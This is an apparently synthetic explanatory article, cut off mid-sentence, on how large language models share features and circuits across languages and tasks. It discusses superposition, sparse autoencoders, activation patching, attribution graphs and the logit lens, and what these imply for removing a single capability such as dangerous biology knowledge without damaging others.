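# Shared representations across languages and tasks in large language models, and what they mean for isolating one capability

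## Features, circuits and three meanings of sharing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train these models on open-ended data, meaning a broad corpus not selected for a fixed list of tasks. It includes web pages, books and computer code, and covers dozens of languages. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are then used to translate Kazakh, complete Python functions and explain how vaccines work. Researchers who examine the inside of these networks often find that the same parts are active in several languages or tasks.

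This becomes a practical problem when someone wants to remove one capability. For example, a developer might want a model to lose whatever would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but keep the rest of its biology. Whether one capability can be isolated in a network trained on many subjects depends largely on its entanglement, the degree to which it shares representations, components or weights with the rest of the network, so that changing one changes the other. But "sharing" can mean at least three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

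### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

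Each layer contains many attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head can carry information about the Colosseum to the last position, where the model has to produce a city. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream. The MLP then processes each token separately. It passes the token's vector through many neurons, simple units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold or a similar function, and adds the result back to the stream.

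An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons below that point for every dimension of the stream, and about the same number above it. The stream therefore has to carry a great deal of information in relatively few dimensions.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) that corresponds to a recognisable concept or property. If feature *i* has direction *W<sub>i</sub>* and is active with strength *x<sub>i</sub>*, the activation vector is the sum *x*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub> + … A standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction.

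A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, invent a teaching example that is much tidier than real circuits. The model has to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

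Few neurons in language models stand for just one feature; many respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that unrelated features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and all the features active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, networks of this kind stored extra ones, which meant the features were no longer all at right angles. When one feature is active, those that overlap with it then look slightly active too, which is called interference. Rare features are seldom active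 together, and a threshold can filter out the faint false signals, so the network still benefits from storing more features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it very unclear how much of this generalises from toy networks to real ones.

### Tools for finding features and testing them

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will match one concept, even where individual neurons do not.

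A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder describes what an MLP does. The transcoder takes the MLP's input, passes it through a much wider layer in which few units are active, and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can then swap it in for the MLP and trace which features feed into which others. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. Transcoders can have many features; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 each.

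In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, which makes the resulting circuits shorter. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. The substitute model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts, after the team had filtered out the easy ones. That is impressive for a readable substitute, but it leaves a lot of room for the substitute to work differently from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen. In a toy logic network whose workings were known, the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. So a diagram in which French and English run through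 one feature describes the substitute, and may not describe the original. Ameisen and colleagues test their diagrams by perturbing features in the original model, and report broad agreement with some deviations.

Learned dictionaries may also be less necessary than they seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. If that holds up, researchers can look for sharing in the neurons directly, without relying on a second network to identify features.

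Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects a model's output by replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another. For example, a researcher can save the activations from "The Louvre is in", run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The choice of prompts affects which components the experiment can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead would locate where the model stores the prompt's language, while the mechanism that recalls the fact may be the same in both languages.

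Patching an activation from a run with the wrong behaviour into a run with the right behaviour shows whether the component is necessary for that behaviour, while patching in the other direction shows whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can meet one condition without meeting the other, because components can depend on one another or stand in for one another.

Ablation is a blunter test that switches off a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average over a dataset, to see what depends on it. This removes everything the component carried, including the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric, or how the prompt is corrupted, can change which parts of a model seem important.

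### Similarity, common use and damage

These tools help distinguish three things that "shared" can mean. The first is similarity, where a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. The second is common use, where the same component causally contributes to the output in both cases. The third is damage, where removing one capability makes the other worse.

Even when sharing means similarity, the terms are used loosely. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". In the first, sentences with similar meanings have representations that are closer together than those of sentences with different meanings. In the second, a classifier trained on one language also recognises the relevant patterns in another. Alignment in either sense shows what an outside observer can extract from the activations, but not which parts of the network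 use that information.

Two languages could have similar representations in a model without sharing the components that use them. Suppose a model represents "capital city" along the same direction in English and Korean, but one attention head uses that direction in English text and a different head uses it in Korean text. Every similarity score at that layer would be high, but ablating the English head would not affect how the model processes Korean.

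In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) ran something close to a controlled test. They trained small transformers on games of Othello written in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the same moves. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to reconstruct the 64 squares of the board from the model's activations in one language, and applied it to another. The probe got 53% of the squares right when two simple languages had no tokens in common, and 97% when they had four. By that measure, the model with four common tokens represented the board the same way in both languages. Yet aligned representations alone were not enough for further training in one language to improve play in the other. Play improved only when the model also had to give its answers in a vocabulary common to all the languages.

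The experiment refutes the assumption that similar representations must function as a single representation. It does not prove that the two languages used different components, because it measured whether learning transfers and did not trace the components themselves.

Results from natural languages support the same conclusion. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) took XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that analyses text but does not generate it, and trained it further to bring its representations of pairs of languages closer together. The measured distances shrank mostly in the middle layers, but the effect on task performance varied widely. Aligning whole sentences in German and English raised sentence-classification accuracy by 15 points, from 72%, when the team then trained only a final classifying layer.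 When they fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy was 88% with or without alignment. Part of the reason seems to be that the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) for alignment were often nearly at right angles to those for the task, so progress on one brought little progress on the other. XLM-R is small and old by current standards, and a large generative model could behave differently.

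Common use can also occur without similarity. The head in the "Nobel Peace" example copies whatever word came before. Its output after "Nobel" is very different from its output after "Statue", but the component and its function are the same, so a study that only compared activations would miss the common use.

Even when two tasks use the same component, removing it may damage neither, because other components can compensate. In one well-studied task, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to supply "Mary". Attention heads called name movers normally copy the right name to the end. When researchers ablate them, other heads that had been doing little for the task take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. This evidence concerns individual components in narrow tasks,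 though, and gives little indication of whether a network could compensate for losing something as large as a whole capability.

Removing a capability does not require removing the components it shares with others, so with the same amount of sharing, the damage to other capabilities depends on which components are removed. Suppose a model uses one circuit to recall where the Colosseum is, whatever the language, and the aim is to stop it answering in Italian. Deleting the recall circuit would do that, but it would also ruin the English answers. Deleting only the part that turns the answer into Italian would leave the English answers intact.

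The three claims also take different amounts of work to support. Getting a similarity score requires only running the model on two sets of sentences. Showing common use requires an intervention, and showing damage requires carrying out a removal and then testing everything it was supposed to leave intact.

### Reuse and superposition

Two capabilities can overlap inside a network through reuse or superposition. In reuse, two tasks or languages depend on the same component because it does the same work for both, as the recall circuit does for English and Italian. In superposition, unrelated features overlap because the network has more features to represent than dimensions to hold them. More precise targeting can help remove one capability without damaging the other only if the overlap comes from superposition.

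The effect of an overlap is easiest to see with two arrows. Let *a* and *b* be the directions for concepts A and B, each of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A simple way to delete A from the activations is to project it out, which means removing whatever part of each activation lies along *a*. What remains of B is

*b′* = *b* − (*b*·*a*)*a*, with squared length 1 − cos²θ.

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and B loses nothing. At 60 degrees the cosine is ½, so B loses a quarter of its squared length. In coordinates, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (½, √3/2), and deleting the first coordinate of *b* leaves (0, √3/2). A later component that reads along B's original direction then receives three quarters of the signal. In their superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues also add up squared cosines to measure how far a feature shares its dimension with others.

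We can't tell from the angle alone where the overlap came from. In reuse, A and B are both built from a common ingredient *s*, to which A adds its own part *u* and B adds *v*. Suppose *s*, *u* and *v* are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Then *a* = (*s* + *u*)/√2 and *b* = (*s* + *v*)/√2, and the angle between them is again 60 degrees. Projecting out *a* removes a quarter of *b*'s squared length, as before, but projecting out only *u* leaves *b* unchanged. A then keeps *s*, which is half of its squared length. Because B needs *s*, it has to stay, which presumably makes A easier to rebuild later.

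Now suppose the 60-degree angle is an accident of how the network stores A and B, which are unrelated and rarely active at the same time. An edit that acts only when A is active would then hardly ever affect B. It is hard to tell when A is active, though, because B at full strength looks like A at half strength. A threshold between half and full strength would separate them, as long as B never becomes much stronger than usual. The damage to B is therefore avoidable in principle, with a more precise edit or a larger network that has room to keep the two apart. Under reuse, a more precise edit can help only up to a point, because part of A is also part of B.

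Patching can help distinguish a shared circuit from features that merely overlap. If English and Italian use the same recall circuit, then moving the activation that represents the Louvre from an English run into an Italian run about the Colosseum should make the model answer "Paris" in Italian. There is no reason to expect features that merely overlap to substitute for each other this well. Connections between features are harder to judge, because superposition also creates connections that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a network's circuits across prompts rather than one prompt at a time. A connection between a dangerous feature and a harmless one may therefore be part of a computation or only interference.

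Sixty degrees is a severe overlap, and in a space of thousands of dimensions most unrelated concepts may be closer to 90 degrees apart. At 84 degrees, where the cosine is about 0.1, projecting out A removes only about 1% of B's squared length. But a capability such as writing working malware probably occupies more than one direction. If it occupies 25 directions, all at right angles to one another and each at 84 degrees to B, projecting them all out removes about 25% of B's squared length, as much as projecting out a single direction at 60 degrees.

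## Features that respond to one concept in many languages

The simplest case of reuse across languages would be a feature that is active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, Korean or Greek. Researchers have found many features that look like this. Showing that a model uses such a feature in each language is harder, and some of the best-known evidence does not show this.

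### How researchers find a language-independent feature

The search begins with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of feature directions *W<sub>i</sub>* with strengths *f<sub>i</sub>*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *b* is a fixed vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, allow only strengths of zero or more, and train the autoencoder to minimise the average of

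‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub>‖*W*<sub>1</sub>‖ + *f*<sub>2</sub>‖*W*<sub>2</sub>‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on active features, weighted by the constant λ. Neither part includes a term for language, so training does not directly reward features that work in several languages.

The next step is to run the same sentences through the model in two or more languages and compare the activations. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares each feature's average activation over the tokens of an English sentence with its average over the translation, in order to find the features that differ most. Those features can then be used to steer the output language. Researchers looking for language-independent features need a small difference instead, but that is not enough, because a feature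 that responds to full stops would also show a small difference. A feature would be a good candidate if, for example, it averaged 4.0 on English sentences about bridges, 3.8 on their Korean translations, and almost zero on sentences about cooking in either language.

Finally, researchers intervene by setting the feature's strength to zero (ablation) or to a high value (amplification), and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. They have to do this in every language they want to make a claim about, because an intervention in English shows only that the model uses the feature in English.

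### The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Anthropic published what it called the first detailed look inside a modern production-grade language model. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had reported features from a one-layer transformer.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

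One feature in the largest dictionary activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. For each sentence, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text.

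To test whether the feature influences the output, the team fixed it at ten times its highest observed value. When asked about its physical form, the model then described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but the demonstrations used English prompts. For the other languages, the team showed only that the feature is active, which does not establish whether the model's answers in Korean, for example, depend on it.

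### Grammatical number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, went further by testing interventions in several languages. They searched two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, for features that represent grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English. Aya-23-8B's developers designed it for 23 languages, and the study used those languages for both models.

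For each concept and language, the team trained a probe on activations from the middle layer. They then estimated how much each dictionary feature contributed to the probe's output, using a faster approximation of activation patching. This approximation multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists across languages.

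The lists overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of 32, a 50% overlap means about 21 shared features. The overlap was similar in the two models, despite their different training data. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

The team counted a feature as multilingual if it made the list in at least two languages. This is a low bar, because two closely related languages would be enough. But they also ranked the multilingual features by how many languages they mattered in and how strong their effects were. Ablating only the top quarter lowered the performance of the Llama-3 probes to 64% on average. Ablating all the multilingual features lowered it to 61%, which the team describes as near chance. Most of the effect therefore came from the top quarter,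 the features that mattered most strongly and in the most languages.

These ablations show which features the probes use, but the model could use different information about number or gender. The team's second experiment tested the model directly by changing features while it translated. They picked one feature per concept by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest observed value. They left the reconstruction error in the activations so that the dictionary's inaccuracies would not affect the output. If the chosen feature represents the past tense, for example, amplifying it should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation.

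The languages were English, French, German and Turkish, with 64 examples in each setting. Changing a single feature often changed the grammar of the translation, though for some concepts it often did not. The edits were fairly selective, since the outputs of probes for other concepts rarely changed. Features for different concepts overlapped somewhat. Pairs of grammatical values shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, while masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Languages often mark those two together, as in the French pronoun "il".

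Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength of the edits for each concept and language, and some edits produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the generated text. The experiment shows that amplifying one direction can cause the same grammatical change in several languages. To test whether the model also depends on that direction when it writes normally, researchers would have to ablate it and see whether the model starts making grammatical errors in each language.

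### Does translation use the same components as other tasks?

If a model uses many of the same features for several languages, it may not need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages it translates between. It could convert the source sentence into abstract features and then express them in the target language. Linguists call such a language-neutral representation an interlingua. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested three predictions of this idea.

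One prediction is that a model's ability in each of two languages separately should determine how well it translates between them. The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Scores on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of knowledge, explained 74% of the variance in BLEU across pairs of 18 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and 51% in Aya-23-8B. Adding an interaction between the two languages' scores barely improved either figure.

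That interaction term only multiplies the two scores, so it could miss a mechanism specific to one pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese. A more flexible model, which gives each language one value as a source and another as a target, explained 93% of the variance in BLEU for Llama and 88% for Aya. That leaves little variance for specific pairs to explain, although several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of scores.

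The causal evidence comes from attention heads rather than dictionary features. For all 56 translation directions between eight languages, the team estimated how much each head raised the probability of a correct translation when the prompt contained the matching source sentence instead of a different one. Many of the same heads mattered across directions, and some were in the top 20 for every direction.

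For each target language, the team ablated the ten heads that helped most. BLEU fell by roughly twice as much as when they ablated random heads in the same layers. The ablation also made the models worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on GlobalMMLU, again by more than random ablation did. This suggests that translation and question answering share some components. The effect was smaller on a test of grammar, which makes it harder to connect these heads to the grammatical features in the earlier study. The experiment measured the heads' effects only at the last token of the prompt, so it may have missed computations at earlier tokens.

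The third prediction is that training on ordinary text in a new language should improve translation, even without examples of translation. The team trained models further on text that was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German. Llama-3.1-8B's score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8. When trained on paired Xhosa and English sentences instead, it scored 24.9. In TinyAya, a 3-billion-parameter model, training on ordinary text produced a gain 73% as large as training on paired sentences did.

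The Xhosa result fits the hypothesis but is weaker evidence than the ablations. A model that understands Xhosa better would probably translate it better even if it had a dedicated translation mechanism. Brinton and colleagues also note that models may need to see translations during their original training to develop multilingual representations at all. They expect translation to rely on a mixture of mechanisms, with an interlingua doing a large part of the translation.

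### Concepts that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders represent concepts as directions, but a model could arrange some concepts along a curve or surface, such as the days of the week around a circle. An autoencoder might then need several features to cover the circle, each active for a different part of it. If it divided the circle differently for English and Mandarin, counting shared features would underestimate how much the two languages have in common within the model.

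Ablation would also remove less than it seems to. If each day is a point (cos φ, sin φ) on the circle, deleting the first coordinate leaves sin φ, which retains half of the squared length on average. Some days would become harder to tell apart, but much of the information about the day would remain. To remove such a concept, someone would have to find the whole surface it occupies.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, look for concepts without assuming that they are directions. They compress each layer's activations to 50 dimensions and group tokens that lie close together, so a cluster can be curved. To compare languages, they find clusters in a mixture of English and Mandarin text, then run 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through the model. For each sentence, they calculate the share of its tokens in each cluster. The overlap between two sentences is the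 sum, over all clusters, of the smaller of their two shares. It is 1 if the shares are identical in every cluster and 0 if the sentences have no clusters in common.

Unrelated sentences also overlap, for instance because both contain punctuation. The team therefore shuffled the Mandarin sentences and measured the overlap again. The results below are averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Translated pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
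|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Most of the raw overlap is unrelated to meaning, since shuffled pairs produce it too. The remaining overlap is close to zero in GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, and clearest in the Qwen models. GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the others, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training data.

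The difference peaks early, between layers 2 and 10 in the multilingual models. Much of it comes from clusters that Specht and colleagues did not label, and they suggest that punctuation and sentence structure may explain some of the grammatical overlap. In a typical layer, more than half of the tokens did not belong to any cluster. The multilingual comparison involved no interventions, so it measures similarity and cannot show that a model uses the clusters. It also does not show that the shared concepts are curved, because the method would find clusters along a straight line too. The comparison's main contribution is to show that some overlap between English and Mandarin appears even without a dictionary of directions.

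### Do dictionaries create the features that researchers find?

Different dictionaries may divide the same model's activations differently. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. A dictionary could also merge features. If a model represents the past tense along directions 20 degrees apart in English and French, a small dictionary might cover both with one feature halfway between them. Researchers would then find one bilingual feature, even though the model has a separate direction for each language.

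A larger dictionary has more room to separate languages, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest of the three. But even that dictionary was far from complete. The team found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. So the dictionary may also have missed features for the bridge in particular languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English favour patterns common in English, and can lose both rare language-specific features and patterns that connect languages. The grammar study trained its dictionaries on mostly English text. If they missed a feature specific to Turkish plurals, for example, the model's features would look more widely shared across languages than they are. The team checked that the dictionaries could reconstruct activations in other languages, which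 makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

However, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers.

Even a real feature can have a misleading name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The original study also found that the feature activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions. The study defends the name on the grounds that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable, but ablating the feature would remove the weak activations too, which could change how the model handles text about other things.

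Dictionaries can also miss directions that clearly matter. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to make Gemma-3-4B answer in English when it was supposed to translate into another language. Patching the full activation at the right layer put 76–97% of the outputs into English. Using dictionary features instead put only 0–5% into English, no more than without any intervention, even though the dictionary's reconstruction errors were only about 4–10% of the activation's length. Failing to find a feature for something is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

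Some of the evidence still holds despite these objections because it depends on interventions. In the example of the two past-tense directions, the merged feature would be 10 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.98, so amplifying it would push the activations almost entirely in the right direction for both languages. The edits in the grammar study therefore still show that one change can work in several languages, but not that the model has exactly one feature for each concept. The 50% overlap is less secure because it counts entries in a particular dictionary. The evidence from ablating attention heads does not depend on a dictionary.

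Qian and Scherrer also moved content between languages without a feature dictionary. They chose reading-comprehension questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but incorrectly in another. They then copied the activation at the last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Gemma answered 22% of the questions correctly with the copy at layer 16 and 71% with it at layer 17, halfway through the model. When the activation came from a different question, accuracy stayed around 26%, close to chance with four options. They found the same pattern in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

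The model had to answer with a letter from A to D, so the activation behind this result may carry only the chosen letter and not the meaning of the passage. The translation experiments avoid this problem, but their effects were much smaller. In one set, both runs translated into the same language, such as English, but one started from Kashmiri and the other from Hindi. Copying the activation for the same sentence at layer 17 raised a 100-point translation score by 1.8 points, while copying one from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. Information about the particular sentence clearly transferred, but some of it may already have been in the form of words in the target language, since both runs shared that language.

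## How a prompt in any language passes through shared circuits

Features that are active in several languages could still feed into a separate circuit for each language. To find out whether the languages also share circuits, researchers have to trace a computation from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

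### From "small" to "large" in three languages

The team drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. They first replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They kept the attention patterns the original model produced for the prompt and added correction terms wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's. They then traced influence backwards from the answer, discarded whatever had little effect on it, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

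All three graphs have the same overall structure. In the early layers, many features depend on the language, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text or to the beginning of a Chinese document. Early layers also combine tokens into words. The French word "contraire" (opposite) spans several tokens, which together activate features for the concept.

The features that matter most in the middle layers are active in all three languages. One group represents the operation, finding an antonym, and is active at the last token of the prompt. Another represents the operand, smallness, and is active at the word for "small". Together they activate features that promote words for "large". In the later layers, language-specific features combine their output with information about the prompt's language and raise the score of "large", "grand" or "大".

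The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens the attention heads read from. The graphs can't show how this works because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues present the example as a concrete weakness of their approach.

The groups the team labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The count of 10 is closer to what "common use" means, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer much. But it may be too low, because a feature that falls just below the cut-off in one language isn't counted.

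### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

The team tested the graphs by changing features in the original model, and settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers took synonym features from the English prompt "A synonym of 'small' is". In each of the three prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and activated these synonym features instead. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The researchers activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength, which they call unnatural, but the answer changed at about four times normal strength in all three languages.

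Replacing the operand features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, made the model answer with the opposite of "hot" in English, French or Chinese. Replacing the early features that indicate the language changed the language of the answer, but the model still gave the opposite of "small".

The swaps are much better evidence for languages other than English than the Golden Gate Bridge feature was, because features from an English prompt had the same effect in a Chinese one. But at six times their usual strength, those features could also have overwhelmed a Chinese-specific pathway that normally contributes to the answer. The swaps show that the shared pathway can determine the answer in each language, but not how much the model usually relies on it.

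### How much overlaps outside this example

Lindsey and colleagues also measured feature overlap on paragraphs about a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph. As in the grammar study, they scored the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. For a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

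The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for language pairs that do not share an alphabet, such as Chinese and English or Chinese and French. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. Anthropic concludes that sharing increases with scale, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend. Each model also needs its own feature dictionary, and differences between the dictionaries could account for part of the gap.

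This general pattern does not seem to be unique to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders on models trained with different mixtures of languages, and also reports nearly identical representations across languages, followed by language-specific decoding in later layers.

The detailed graphs are harder to generalise from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes. They call these examples existence proofs and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the model processed the French and Chinese versions of a prompt through a tangle of separate pathways, that prompt might well have ended up among the other three quarters.

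### Do models "think in English"?

The shared middle layers could be neutral between languages, or they could work in English, with translation before and after. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* using Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

They used a method called the logit lens. A transformer normally chooses its next token by comparing the last layer's activation vector *h* with a vector *u<sub>t</sub>* for each token *t* in its vocabulary. The dot product *u<sub>t</sub>*·*h* is the token's score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

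*p<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*u<sub>t</sub>*·*h*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*u<sub>s</sub>*·*h*)

The logit lens applies the same formula to the activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist.

In the main task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) without one. The right answer is "花", so neither the prompt nor the answer contains English. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave almost uniform probabilities up to layer 40. It favoured the English word "flower" from layer 41 to 70, and "花" only in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues found the same order in two smaller Llama-2 models, and when the answer was in French, German or Russian.

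Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They reject the interpretation that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. They measured how closely the activations lined up with the vectors of output tokens, relative to how closely those vectors lined up with one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. So while "flower" was the most probable token, most of the activation pointed in directions that the lens can't decode.

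The conversion into probabilities also makes a modest lead look large. Suppose "flower" has a score of 8, "花" has a score of 6, and no other token comes close. The lens then gives "flower" 88% and "花" 12%. A language-neutral concept with a slight lean towards English would look almost entirely English. Tokenisation may add to the effect. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, and when the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English in the middle layers. Most of the Russian and German words were more than one token, and in those languages English came first even for repetition.

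Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend a stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and found that words carrying much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the language of the prompt and answer. This result comes from intervening on the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on the logit lens. However, English text may produce cleaner vectors simply because models handle English best.

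### Moving a concept between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to separate concepts from languages without decoding words from the intermediate layers. They took two translation prompts, one asking for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the answer depended on the layer they chose.

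| Layer of the copied activation | Answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the model combines the output language of one prompt with the concept of the other. This means information about the output language reaches the last token a few layers before information about the concept, and one can change without the other.

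Two explanations fit this result. The model might represent the concept and its language as separate parts, so that the activation for the German word "Buch" is roughly *z*<sub>book</sub> + *z*<sub>German</sub>. Or it might represent "book in German" as a single indivisible unit, and would then need a separate translation mechanism for each pair of languages.

To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept across prompts in five input languages. If the parts are separate, the average is

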